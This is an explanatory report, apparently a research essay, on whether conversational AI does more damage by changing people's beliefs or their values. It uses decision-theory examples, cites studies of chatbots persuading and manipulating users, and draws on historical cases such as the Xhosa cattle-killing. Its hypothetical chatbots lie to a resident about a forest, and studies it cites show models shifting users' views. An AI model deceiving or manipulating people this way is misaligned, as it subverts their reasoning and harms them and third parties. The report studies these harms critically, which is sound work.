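# Is AI Influence on People More Dangerous Through Changed Beliefs or Through Changed Values?

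## Beliefs, values and the ways AI can influence them

Conversational AI systems can influence what people do by changing what they believe to be true or what they care about. Preachers, politicians and advertisers have long done both. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do it too, in private conversations with hundreds of millions of users. Which kind of influence is more worrying matters in practice because the remedies differ. A correction may undo a false claim, but it doesn't help someone who has the facts right and has come to want different things.

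*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Claude, describes someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. Suppose she is a local resident and talks it over with a chatbot. In one version, the chatbot tells her that the land is degraded scrubland, when it is a forest with endangered species, and she believes it. In another, she knows that the land is a forest and what lives there, but the chatbot presses the view that economic needs should override environmental protection until she holds it too. She supports the project in both versions, but in the second she has no false belief about the land that a map or a biologist could correct.

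The lie about scrubland works through the belief channel. It changes the resident's behaviour by changing what she takes to be true, while her final values (what she cares about for its own sake) stay the same. Persuading her to put the economy first works through the value channel, which changes her final values or their relative weight but not her beliefs about the facts. Early evidence suggests that AI can use the value channel as well. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in core moral values after short conversations. Sharma and colleagues also describe a failure that involves neither channel. The resident's beliefs and values stay the same, but she asks an AI to write her public comment and submits one that misstates her position.

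### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually separate beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit", an idea that goes back to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes her 1957 example before criticising what later writers made of it. In the example, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it represents the world as being a certain way and is mistaken if the world is not that way. A desire is like the list because it moves a person to make the world match it.

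Values have the same direction of fit as the list. A value, such as loyalty, fairness or achievement, is a lasting concern that guides what a person wants across many situations. A craving for tea also has this direction of fit, but it is too brief and narrow to count as a value.

The philosopher Michael Smith later tried to turn Anscombe's picture into a description of how beliefs and desires behave. On his account, a belief tends to disappear when a person is faced with an appearance that contradicts it, while a desire tends to persist when she sees that the world doesn't match it, and to move her to change the world. Sobel and Copp think this is wrong about both beliefs and desires. Fred is sure that it will not rain, sees enormous black clouds, admits that it looks like rain, and stays sure. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, until they start losing, and then she supports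 another team. Smith's account is also circular, because it explains belief in terms of appearances, and appearances remove a belief only if the person believes them. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road, for example, never thinks that the road is wet.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say what a belief ultimately is. But to sort cases of influence, it is enough to ask whether the resident would be mistaken if the land turned out to be forest, and she would. Fred's case does show, though, that a belief can survive a great deal of contrary evidence and still be a belief.

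Some philosophers would reject the division between beliefs and values. On a view that may go back to Socrates, wanting something is just believing it good, so every change of values would be a change of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), David Lewis argued that a version of this view leads to contradictions within decision theory, because rational people revise beliefs and desires by different rules. Others have since defended reworded versions. The dispute matters little for the resident. Perhaps "economic needs come before forests" is true or false in some deep sense, but a survey of the land can't settle it, so anyone trying to change her mind back will need some other means of persuasion.

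### Final and instrumental values

People want most things because they believe those things lead to something else. These are instrumental values. A final value is something a person cares about for its own sake. The same thing can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep.

Instrumental values change with beliefs. Someone who wants better health and comes to believe that a certain supplement improves it will start to want the supplement, though her final values haven't changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational person's new desire is stronger the more she wants the end and the more useful the means appears. So a chatbot could make a person want to buy, avoid or vote for many things without changing her final values. Knowing that an AI changed what someone wants is therefore not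 enough to tell whether it changed her beliefs or her final values.

Beliefs about what counts as an instance of a value are harder to classify, because changing them falls on the border between changing beliefs and changing values. A person who cares about tolerance may hold back from shouting at a drunk in the street because holding back is itself tolerant, rather than a means to tolerance. A chatbot that persuades an employee that real loyalty means reporting a colleague changes a belief of this kind. The employee cares about loyalty as much as before, which suggests that only a belief has changed, but what loyalty demands is not simply a matter of fact.

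How people acquire new final values is much less clear. Some may be innate, but others, such as wanting a particular ice hockey team to win, are not. Smith proposed that when a person believes she would want something if she were fully rational, the belief tends to make her want it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that people often come to like something after they start doing it, so a recommendation system built to influence what people click can also change what they like. On either account, a change in belief can lead to a change in values. For example, a false belief can lead someone to act in a way that gives them a new value.

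### When a person acts

A simple rule, adapted from decision theory, puts beliefs and values side by side. A person acts when

p × B > C

where p is the believed chance that the act brings a certain result, B is how much that result matters to the person, and C is the expected cost. The term p is a belief. B is a value, provided that the person wants the result for its own sake; if she wants it only as a means, B has further beliefs hidden inside it. C contains both, because an expected cost depends on how likely a loss seems and on how much the loss would matter.

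Invented numbers can illustrate the resident's choice, if we assume that her support decides whether the project goes ahead. She sees a 50% chance that the project brings lasting jobs, and jobs for her neighbours matter to her at 60 on some scale. She is 90% sure that the project would destroy a living forest, and that loss matters at 50 on the same scale. She declines to support it because the expected benefit (50% of 60, or 30) is smaller than the expected loss (90% of 50, or 45). A large enough change in any one of these two probabilities and two values would reverse her decision.

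| What changes | p × B | C | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (she declines) | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | |
| She believes the land is scrubland | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Belief |
| She believes the jobs are likelier | 0.8 × 60 = 48 | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | Belief |
| She cares less about forests | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | Value |
| She cares more about jobs | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | Value |

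All four changes end in the same act, so behaviour alone may not reveal which term changed.

Because the rule multiplies p by B, each channel depends on the other. A promise of jobs would not move the resident if she cared nothing about jobs or thought them impossible. B has no upper limit, while p cannot exceed 1, but this seems to give the value channel only a limited advantage, because a lie can inflate the size of a result as well as its likelihood (a thousand jobs instead of ten, or eternal life instead of a good harvest). A person who already cares about jobs or about life will respond to the larger prize without any change in her values.

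B can also shift without any lasting change in the person. Someone who cares about a child will be readier to help the child when wide awake than when very sleepy, but presumably cares just as much when sleepy. A person's value priority, the weight she gives to one value relative to others, can therefore differ between the moment of decision and her life in general. A chatbot that keeps the conversation on jobs for twenty minutes might raise the weight a user gives to jobs that evening without changing her general priorities.

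Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, ran experiments with much the same structure, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of these, and knows only some of the effects. A purely calculating target adds up what it likes about each proposal and picks the one with the highest total, so a persuader can win only by choosing which facts to disclose. When the targets were people acting on their own values, OpenAI's model o3 won 66% of its games. It would have won 12% against a calculating target given the same disclosures and the same starting values.

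Moore and colleagues infer that persuaders were probably changing how their targets weighed the outcomes, and not only what they knew. Another of the experiments weakens that inference. In it, people played a role with values the researchers had assigned to them, and earned a bonus for choosing by those values. Even so, o3 persuaded people more often than it persuaded the calculating target, by 49 percentage points, compared with 54 when people used their own values. Something other than changed values must explain most of that gap. One possible explanation is that the calculating target kept its first choice whenever two options looked equally good, while people may have been willing to go along with the persuader.

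### Attitudes and Schwartz's ten values

Pollsters and experimenters often record attitudes, which usually mix beliefs and values. An attitude is favour or disfavour towards a policy, person or thing. The resident's support for the project is an attitude, and every number in the table above contributes to it. Researchers do not always use the words this way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, asked people to state their "belief" about topics in public policy, finance and health on a scale from 0 to 100. Where the topic is whether to back a policy, their answer is an attitude.

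To measure values more directly, psychologists often use the theory of Shalom Schwartz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Attitudes, by contrast, usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. (Schwartz also calls values "beliefs", tied to emotion. He means convictions about what is desirable, which is a wider use of the word than the one defined above.)

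Schwartz identifies ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, with similar motives next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power and achievement, which serve the self, sit opposite benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Self-direction and stimulation, which favour independence and novelty, sit opposite security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, lies between stimulation and achievement. Samples from 67 nations support this structure, although people differ widely in how they rank the ten. The circle is useful for studying influence because it predicts how a change in one value will affect the others. If a conversation really makes someone care more about achievement, for example, benevolence should become somewhat less important to them.

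Schwartz uses the European Social Survey of 2002–3 to illustrate how values contribute to an attitude. More than 35,000 respondents said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who prioritized tradition and conformity tended to disagree, and people who prioritized universalism and hedonism tended to agree. These are correlations, and beliefs could also contribute substantially to the answers. A respondent might disagree because he is attached to tradition or because he believes something false about gay people, and his answer would be the same in either case. Schwartz (2022) adds that a value influences action only when it is both important to the person and relevant in the context. A persuader can therefore influence what people do without changing their values, by using conversation to change which values seem relevant.

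### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is influence through communication, whether by good reasons or bad. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the two in nearly the same way, and treat deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion is different because a threat changes the real consequences of an act, and the victim's belief about those consequences is true.

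Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main definitions by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes difficult cases for each. For example, people readily call nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though nagging hides nothing and peer pressure need not involve a trick.

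Manipulation can change either beliefs or values, and so can fair influence. A biologist's accurate report on the forest changes the resident's beliefs, and so does the lie about scrubland. Asking her to imagine how people who love the place would feel about losing it may change what she cares about without any trick, but an hour of being made to feel guilty may change it just as much.

Unfair influence is harder to recognise when it changes values than when it changes beliefs, however. A belief is faulty if it is false, but there is no equally simple test for a value. Sharma and colleagues propose authenticity as the standard, so a value judgement goes wrong when it does not fit the person's own deeper values. Franklin and colleagues look to people's preferences about their own preferences, including how they want those preferences to form. Both standards seem right but incomplete, and both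 are hard for an outsider to apply. A thorough enough influence might also change the deeper values that the person would have used to check the result.

### What "more dangerous" means

To ask which channel is more dangerous is to ask four things at once.

- How easily can an AI system produce the change?
- How likely is the person, or anyone watching, to detect it?
- How long does it last once the conversation is over?
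- How much harm does it do when it succeeds?

The answers may not all support the same conclusion. A lie that convinces half its audience for a day at most could matter less than a change of values that affects one person in a thousand for decades. The last question covers only influence that succeeds, which avoids counting ease twice.

Detection is a separate question because undetected influence looks the same as no influence. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them, they found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted view of reality. They found no case in which a user's value judgement had actually been distorted. But their method catches such a case only if the user recognises the harm and says so in the same conversation, and they warn against treating the zero as evidence that no such cases occurred.

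Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm occurs when manipulation subverts a person's reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs when the changed belief or behaviour goes against the person's own interests. The lie about scrubland therefore does the resident process harm even if the project turns out well for her. Neither category covers her neighbours, who lose the forest without ever having spoken to the chatbot. Many victims of wars and persecutions are in the same position.

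## Telling a changed belief from a changed value

Suppose a town council plans to close the local hospital, and two residents, Paul and Ben, are deciding whether to join a protest march. Each thinks the march has a 10% chance of saving the hospital (p = 0.1). Each values saving it, for the patients' own sake, at 50 on some scale (B = 50), and counts a day of marching as a loss of 10 (C = 10). Since p × B is 5, which is less than C, both stay home.

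Then each of them talks to a chatbot. Paul's chatbot tells him, falsely, that marches like this one succeed three times in ten, and he believes it. Ben's chatbot tells him nothing new, but it gets him to dwell on the patients until he cares three times as much about their welfare, and the change lasts. Now p × B is 15 for both Paul (0.3 × 50) and Ben (0.1 × 150), so both march, and someone watching could not tell which of them had come because of a lie.

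### The correction test

One way to find out is to tell both men the truth and see who still marches. In this correction test, if the new behaviour stops when a person learns the facts, it rested on a belief. When Paul learns that the chance is 10%, his p × B falls back to 5 and he stays home. Ben already believed this, so his p × B is still 15 and he marches.

With real people, the tester has to check that the correction worked. If Paul only half believes it and settles on 25%, his p × B is 12.5 and he still marches, although his values never changed. Some beliefs are also self-sealing. They come with an explanation for any evidence against them ("the council made up those figures"), so a correction may not weaken them at all. The correction should also restore the earlier belief and go no further. If Ben heard that the chance was only 5%, he would stay home too (5% of 150 is 7.5), and he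 would look like someone who had acted on a false belief.

Stopping doesn't prove that a person's values stayed the same, either. Suppose a chatbot raises a third resident's p from 0.1 to 0.15 and her B from 50 to 90. She marches because the product is now 13.5. Neither change alone would have been enough, since 0.15 × 50 is 7.5 and 0.1 × 90 is 9. She goes home once her belief is corrected, but she still cares nearly twice as much about the patients as she used to.

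An attitude that survives a correction may rest on another belief rather than on a changed value. In three experiments, Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found that negative political information continued to shape attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, used a news article about a fictional fraud to study one possible explanation. They propose that readers also infer what sort of person the accused is and how he tends to behave, and that these inferences may survive when the original claim does not. For example, people may accept that a politician never took a certain bribe but still believe he is the type who takes bribes. The tester has to correct that second belief as well before concluding anything about values.

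The test also works only if the belief is false. If Paul's chatbot had told him something true about marches, nobody could honestly tell him otherwise. A researcher could still ask Paul whether he would march if the chance were 10%, but would have to rely on Paul's prediction of what he would do.

### Why choices alone are not enough

Perhaps an observer could skip the correction and let Paul and Ben bet on whether the march will save the hospital. Paul should accept odds that Ben refuses. Economists have long measured beliefs this way, but the method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the bettor whatever the outcome.

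That assumption can easily be false. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, imagines a man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, and asks how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She loves him, and extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered. Suppose she thinks recovery is 50% likely and a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in that case. She will be indifferent between winning $1 if he recovers and winning $2 if he does not. But a stranger who thinks recovery is 67% likely, and to whom a dollar is worth the same either way, will make the same bets.

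The wife is not a special case. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, says that a person judges an act by taking each way that things could turn out, multiplying its probability by how much she would value what the act gives her in that case, and adding up the results. If μ(s) is her probability for outcome s and u(s) is the value, an observer can replace μ(s) with almost any other probability ν(s), provided that he also rescales the value:

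ν(s) × [μ(s) / ν(s)] × u(s) = μ(s) × u(s)

Every act keeps the same total, so both descriptions predict the same choices. Choices alone therefore do not determine a person's beliefs and values separately. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory assumes that values do not vary with the state of the world. He conceded in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

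*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) gives a political example of this problem. A local expert expects a candidate to win an election, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she would not care about any money she won by betting on him. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and anyone who relied on her bets would conclude that she expects him to lose.

The simplest remedy is to ask people what they believe, although their answers may differ from the beliefs they act on. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, instead examine how preferences change with new information. In their example, a football fan choosing between the stadium and his television says in advance what he would do under different weather forecasts. If he would go to the stadium only when the chance of rain is below 10%, an observer learns something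 about how much he minds rain, whatever weather he currently expects. The method assumes that a forecast changes the fan's estimate of the chance of rain, but not how much he would mind it. The correction test makes the same assumption.

The fan's question also works for the march. Paul should say he would go if the chance of success were above 20% (10 divided by 50), the same threshold as before he met the chatbot. Ben's threshold has fallen from 20% to about 7% (10 divided by 150). We can learn this without correcting anything, but only if both men know what odds they would accept.

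Other methods rely on similar hypothetical questions. Tsakas describes a 1990 method by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in which people compare gambles in different states of the world. The wife might compare a prize in a world where her husband has recovered with a larger prize in a world where he has not. She can think about that comparison but will never face it as a choice. Baccelli argues that every complete solution must go beyond actual choices in some similar way.

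Tsakas's own method is consistent with this, even though it uses only bets, because it adds an assumption. The husband enters a drug trial in which he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. Once his health is settled, his wife doesn't care which he had, so her bets about the drug are trustworthy. Suppose they show that she would think it 75% likely that he had the drug if he recovered, and 25% likely if he did not. Weighted by how likely she thinks recovery is, these figures must average to the 50% chance that he got the drug. She must therefore think recovery is 50% likely overall, and 25% likely if he is on the placebo. The method replaces the implausible assumption that she values money equally whether or not he recovers with one that is much easier to accept, that she doesn't care about the treatment apart from its result.

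The result also depends on people following expected utility theory. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, shows that if people depart from that theory when the odds are unknown, an observer can often use their choices to identify their beliefs and values separately. But the observer has to know which theory their choices follow.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes, and therefore her false beliefs. Even an observer who could predict everything she does could not work out the reward function, because for any set of wants there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour. If Ben's actions help patients, he may care about them and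 choose sensible ways to help, or he may wish them harm and always choose the act that most frustrates his wishes. Both descriptions fit everything he does, so watching him in more situations would not show which is true.

Preferring the simpler explanation would not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and the program for a malicious, self-defeating Ben is only slightly longer than the program for a kind, sensible one. They also argue that some absurd descriptions are simpler than any sensible one, for example that Ben wants nothing and just behaves as he does. This part of the argument is informal, because nobody has written out the sensible description in full. They conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, and that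 people must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives.

The difference between Paul and Ben is still real, but every study of influence depends on assumptions. In an experiment, these are fairly mild. Researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot or a control group, so that the groups start out alike on average. They can ask people directly about their beliefs and values, if they assume that most answer honestly. They can correct a fact people have wrong, if they assume that the correction doesn't change their final values. And they can assume that most people act more or less sensibly on what they believe and want, which rules out the malicious Ben.

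### Carry-over and different means

Another test is whether the change carries over to unrelated situations. Ben cares more about patients, so he should also be more willing to give blood. Paul's false belief about marches has nothing to do with giving blood, so he should be as willing as before. Schwartz's circle also predicts that Ben will care slightly less about achievement.

The test fails when a belief is broad or a value is narrow. If Paul had come to believe that politicians always give in to public pressure, he would probably sign more petitions and write more letters, and the change would look like a new value. If Ben had come to love only this hospital, because his children were born there, he might be no more willing to give blood than before.

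An observer can also check whether a person accepts a different means to the same end. Suppose both men hear of a legal appeal on the hospital's behalf and know that it has a 10% chance of success. Helping with it would cost each of them 10. The lie about marches doesn't affect what Paul thinks of the appeal, so he declines, because its expected value to him is only 5 (0.1 × 50). Ben agrees, because its expected value to him is 15 (0.1 × 150). This test works only if the observer already knows what both men believe about the appeal.

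| | Paul (p = 0.3, B = 50) | Ben (p = 0.1, B = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| The march | 15: goes | 15: goes |
| The march, once he knows the chance is 10% | 5: stays home | 15: goes |
| Chance of success that would make him go | above 20% | above about 7% |
| The legal appeal | 5: declines | 15: helps |
| Giving blood | as willing as before | more willing |

The different-means test can also show that someone has come to value the act itself. If a resident turns down an appeal that is cheaper than the march and more likely to succeed, she may want to march for its own sake and not only to save the hospital. But people refuse means for other reasons. A pacifist may want a war to end and still refuse to help end it by force. The resident may distrust lawyers, in which case a belief about the appeal explains her refusal. Sometimes the act is part of the end. If the resident wants to be loyal to her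 neighbours, and to her that consists of standing beside them, there may be no other means to offer her.

### Moral judgements and Lewis's argument

Suppose a chatbot convinces Ben that closing the hospital would be wrong. On some theories of ethics, this is a belief about an objective fact, so by the definitions used here he has changed a belief. On other theories there is no such fact, and he has changed what he cares about. A researcher can use the correction test without knowing which theories are right. The result is the same either way, because there is no agreed fact about right and wrong with which to correct him.

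If wanting something is just believing it good, then a changed value is itself a changed belief. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, describes a case that seems to support this view. A philosophy department has to choose between Neiss, an old friend and pleasant colleague, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, apparently against all your desires, because you believe that hiring him would be good. Lewis replies that some desires are "cold". You were moved by a desire to hire the best candidate, even though it brought no enthusiasm or pleasure with it.

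His formal argument against the view has two premises. The first, which he wants to refute, is that the strength of a rational person's desire for something equals the probability she gives to its being good. The second, called Invariance, is that learning that something is true doesn't change how much she wants it. Together they imply that learning the hospital will survive can never change how likely she thinks it is that its survival is good.

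An example adapted from *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) shows how this fails. Suppose a resident gives a 50% chance to the hospital's survival and, independently, a 50% chance to its survival being good. The four possible combinations each have a 25% chance. She then learns that at least one of the two claims is true, which leaves three equally likely combinations. Survival is good in two of them, so the strength of her desire for it is now 2/3. If she then learned that the hospital will survive, two combinations would remain, and survival is good in only one. Her desire would drop to 1/2, which would violate Invariance. Lewis concludes that the first premise is false.

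Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that the contradiction comes from a strange piece of news, "at least one of these is true", which mixes a claim about what will happen with a claim about what is good. They show that if a person's factual and evaluative beliefs are independent, and she learns only facts, both premises can hold together. If the facts do bear on what she thinks is good, there is no reason to expect learning them to leave her desires unchanged, so Invariance loses its appeal. Bradley and Stefánsson go further and argue that Invariance is inconsistent with the decision theory Lewis was using.

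Others accept Lewis's result but deny that it settles much. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that both sides should agree on a different thesis, that a rational person wants things to the extent of their expected goodness. This thesis is consistent with decision theory. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that Lewis's proof works only if "this is good" expresses the same claim however a person's outlook changes, which is false on some theories of ethics.

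Given these replies, Lewis's proof does not seem to rule out that Ben's new concern is a belief. But Bradley and List's reply relies on a distinction between factual and evaluative claims, and that distinction is enough to classify influence.

### Attention, trust and identity

Often a conversation changes only what a person is paying attention to. If Ben's concern for the patients had risen to 150 during the conversation and fallen back to 50 by the next morning, that temporary change in his value priorities would still belong to the value channel. A researcher could detect it by asking him again the next day. Attention can also affect beliefs. Talk about successful marches might make success seem more likely to Ben even if he already knew every example, so a researcher should measure p as well as B.

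Trust in a source is usually a belief. If Paul comes to trust a chatbot, he thinks that what it tells him is likely to be true, and its record could show that he is wrong. This belief can affect hundreds of others. It can also affect whether he accepts a correction from someone else, so a correction test is more informative when the correction comes from a source he already trusts. If he trusts the chatbot to tell him what ought to matter in life, no record could show whether it is reliable, so a change in that kind of trust is closer to a change in moral judgement.

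Changes of identity are the hardest of these cases to classify. Someone who starts to think of herself as an activist may form new beliefs about what activists do and who else is one, and may also feel a new loyalty to them. Franklin and colleagues point out that people can want to be a certain sort of person even at a cost to themselves. She might turn down the legal appeal on the grounds that activists march instead, and it would be hard to tell how much of her refusal came from belief and how much from loyalty. Unless a study measures beliefs and values separately, a change of identity is best treated as a change in both.

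### Values that began with a false belief

A lie can also cause a real change in values that lasts after the lie is corrected. Imagine that a chatbot tells Ben that the council is closing the hospital to punish his part of town. He spends months campaigning with the patients and grows attached to them. Then he learns that the story was false, believes the correction, and keeps campaigning. The correction test would correctly classify his current motive as a value. But he started campaigning because of a false belief, and stopping the lie in time would have prevented both the campaigning and the change in his values.

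In a case like this, a researcher needs to ask separately how the change began, which matters for preventing such influence, and what sustains it now, which matters for undoing it. Ben's case can look just like the ones that van Huijstee and colleagues have in mind, in which a person accepts a correction but keeps a related false belief. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask Ben what else he believes about the council.

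### A working rule for classifying studies

The studies of AI and of religions and ideologies in the following sections rarely include all of these tests. This report therefore classifies a change as one of belief or value by what the researchers measured rather than by the content of the message, since a list of facts can change values and a moral appeal can change beliefs.

- Belief: people's answers to a factual question changed, and any new behaviour stopped once they accepted a correction. A study that measured only factual answers also belongs here, but it is not evidence about behaviour.
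- Value: a measure of what people care about changed while their relevant factual beliefs stayed the same. Moral judgements belong here unless a change in factual beliefs explains them. If nobody measured people again later, the change may have been only a temporary shift in priorities.
- Mixed: beliefs and values both changed, or the researchers measured only an attitude or an act and did nothing to separate the two.

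By this rule, Google DeepMind's results on policy questions are mixed, and so are those of Moore and colleagues, whose experiments did not clearly separate changed beliefs from changed values. When a correction removes only part of a change, the result also counts as mixed until someone has checked for beliefs the correction left in place.

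## How religions and ideologies mobilise people through beliefs

A person with ordinary values can do extreme things if she is badly wrong about the world. A mother who thinks her child's medicine is poison will fight the nurse who brings it, because she loves her child. Religions and political movements may often have mobilised people this way. Their followers wanted what most people want, such as safety, food and the company of those they love, and came to believe that killing, dying or giving up everything they owned would bring it. If so, an influence that changes only beliefs can be very dangerous.

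False beliefs can affect any part of the rule p × B > C. A spell that supposedly stops bullets makes fighting seem safe, a promise of heaven makes the reward seem enormous, and a warning of imminent attack makes doing nothing seem dangerous.

### Spells against bullets in eastern Congo

Until 2012, Hutu militiamen regularly raided the village of Bulambika, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. They robbed, raped and killed, and villagers could not safely work in their more distant fields. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra (2017), in *Why being wrong can be right*, describe how the raids ended. An elder dreamed that his ancestors were teaching him to make young men bulletproof. He made a powder from roots, plants and animal organs he collected in a distant forest, gave it to a goat and had other villagers shoot at the goat, which survived. After that, young men who would once have run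 from a raid went through the ritual, stayed and fought. At first they had only machetes, but they took guns from the men they killed. By March 2015, Bulambika had been at peace for two years.

Bullets killed some of these fighters, but the villagers did not conclude that the spell was useless. The protection was supposed to last only hours or days, and Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra list several conditions attached to it, including no drinking rainwater, no eating zucchini and no looking backwards in battle. It was hard to find out whether a dead man had drunk rainwater, so his death was as consistent with a broken rule as with a false spell. Other common conditions forbade fighters to rape, or to rob or kill civilians, so a false belief could also restrain the people who held it.

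Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra use a game with two defenders to explain why such a belief might spread. Each man chooses an effort e of at most 1. Their efforts produce safety worth √(e₁ × e₂) to each of them, but each man's effort also lowers his own payoff by ½e². A believer thinks it lowers his payoff by only γ × ½e², where γ is less than 1.

When the two men's efforts are equal, a small increase in one man's effort adds half that amount to each man's safety. The burden of the increase seems to him to be γ × e per unit, where e is his effort, so he stops when γ × e = ½, or e = 1/(2γ). A man who judges the burden correctly (γ = 1) stops at ½. But the increase benefits both men, so the pair would do best if each continued to 1. They both do so if a spell makes fighting seem half as burdensome as it is (γ = ½).

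The table gives the results, with each man's payoff calculated from the true cost. The lone believer is an extra case, worked out from the same equations.

| Who believes in the spell | Effort of A | Effort of B | Payoff of A | Payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Both, mildly (γ = ¾) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Both, strongly (γ = ½) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
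| Only A, strongly (γ = ½) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.354 | 0.530 |

A lone believer does worse than he would if nobody believed, while the sceptic beside him does better than anyone else in the table. Each man would therefore prefer that everyone but him believed, and a sceptic has a reason to keep his doubts to himself. The belief can also be too strong. If effort had no maximum, a spell that made fighting seem only a quarter as costly as it is would raise both men's effort to 2 and leave each with a payoff of zero.

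The evidence for this explanation is limited to interviews, focus groups and a case study of one village. Nobody measured what the young men thought of their chances before and after the ritual, or what they cared about, and nobody tried to correct their beliefs. Villages that trusted a spell and lost would also be harder to find and interview. Many people in Bulambika had seen the militia kill friends and relatives, which could make a man want to fight whether or not he believed the spell would protect him from bullets. The shared ritual may also have strengthened the group's bonds.

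By the working rule in the previous section, the case counts as mixed, but belief seems to be a large part of it. Of 53 armed groups in the region whose methods Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra could learn about, 46 used spells, and elders revised the spells as weapons changed. An older spell relied on hand movements to stop bullets from leaving a gun, and elders replaced it when machine guns proved too fast for it. Elders who revised a spell to keep up with faster guns presumably believed it would affect the bullets.

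### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The belief held in Bulambika may well have saved the village, but a prophecy contributed to a catastrophe among the Xhosa in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa.

In 1856 a Xhosa girl named Nongqawuse said she had met two men who gave the names of people long dead. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) reports that they told her the whole nation would rise from the dead if people slaughtered all their cattle. The cattle had to be killed because people defiled by witchcraft had reared them. People were also to stop cultivating, and to prepare by digging large new grain pits and building new houses and cattle folds. Over thirteen months, about 85% of Xhosa men killed their cattle and destroyed their corn. About 400,000 cattle died, about 40,000 people starved, and at least as many left home to look for food. The colonial government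 then gave away almost all the land the Xhosa still held.

The believers' hopes were easy to understand. Chief Mhala expected to be young again and to see his father and his other dead relatives. Believers also expected that the blind would see, the cattle would be healthy and nobody would go without anything. People still cared about the cattle they killed. Peires describes owners who loved each animal individually and depended on the herd for their whole livelihood.

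The prophecy was also easier to believe than it now seems. The Xhosa already thought that the dead remained close to the living, that sickness in cattle could be a punishment for wrongdoing, and that sacrifice could put things right. Missionaries had been telling them for decades that the dead would rise. Rumours even spread that the Russians, then fighting Britain in the Crimea, were dead Xhosa warriors on their way to help. Peires concludes that the central beliefs were "neither irrational nor atavistic", and that this is probably why they were so deadly.

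Disease made the sacrifice seem smaller. Lungsickness, a cattle infection, had reached the Cape in 1853, and one chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle to it. A man who expects his herd to die anyway gives up little by killing it, so C is low even before anyone promises him anything. King Sarhili, whose support the movement needed, at first kept his corn and apparently slaughtered only from infected herds. Peires calls lungsickness a necessary but not sufficient cause, since it later spread all over Africa without producing anything similar. The Xhosa had also lost a series of wars and much of their land, and were crowded onto what remained.

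Historians have argued about the causes ever since. Governor George Grey blamed a plot by the chiefs to start a war, while according to Peires, most Xhosa in the 1980s blamed a plot by Grey. An opinion article in Daily Maverick (2025) treats the killing as a cull to stop the disease. If so, the Xhosa acted on a sensible belief about infection, not a false one about the dead. Some certainly did, because people had begun slaughtering cattle for fear of lungsickness before Nongqawuse's vision. But a cull would not explain why they also destroyed their grain and refused to plant more.

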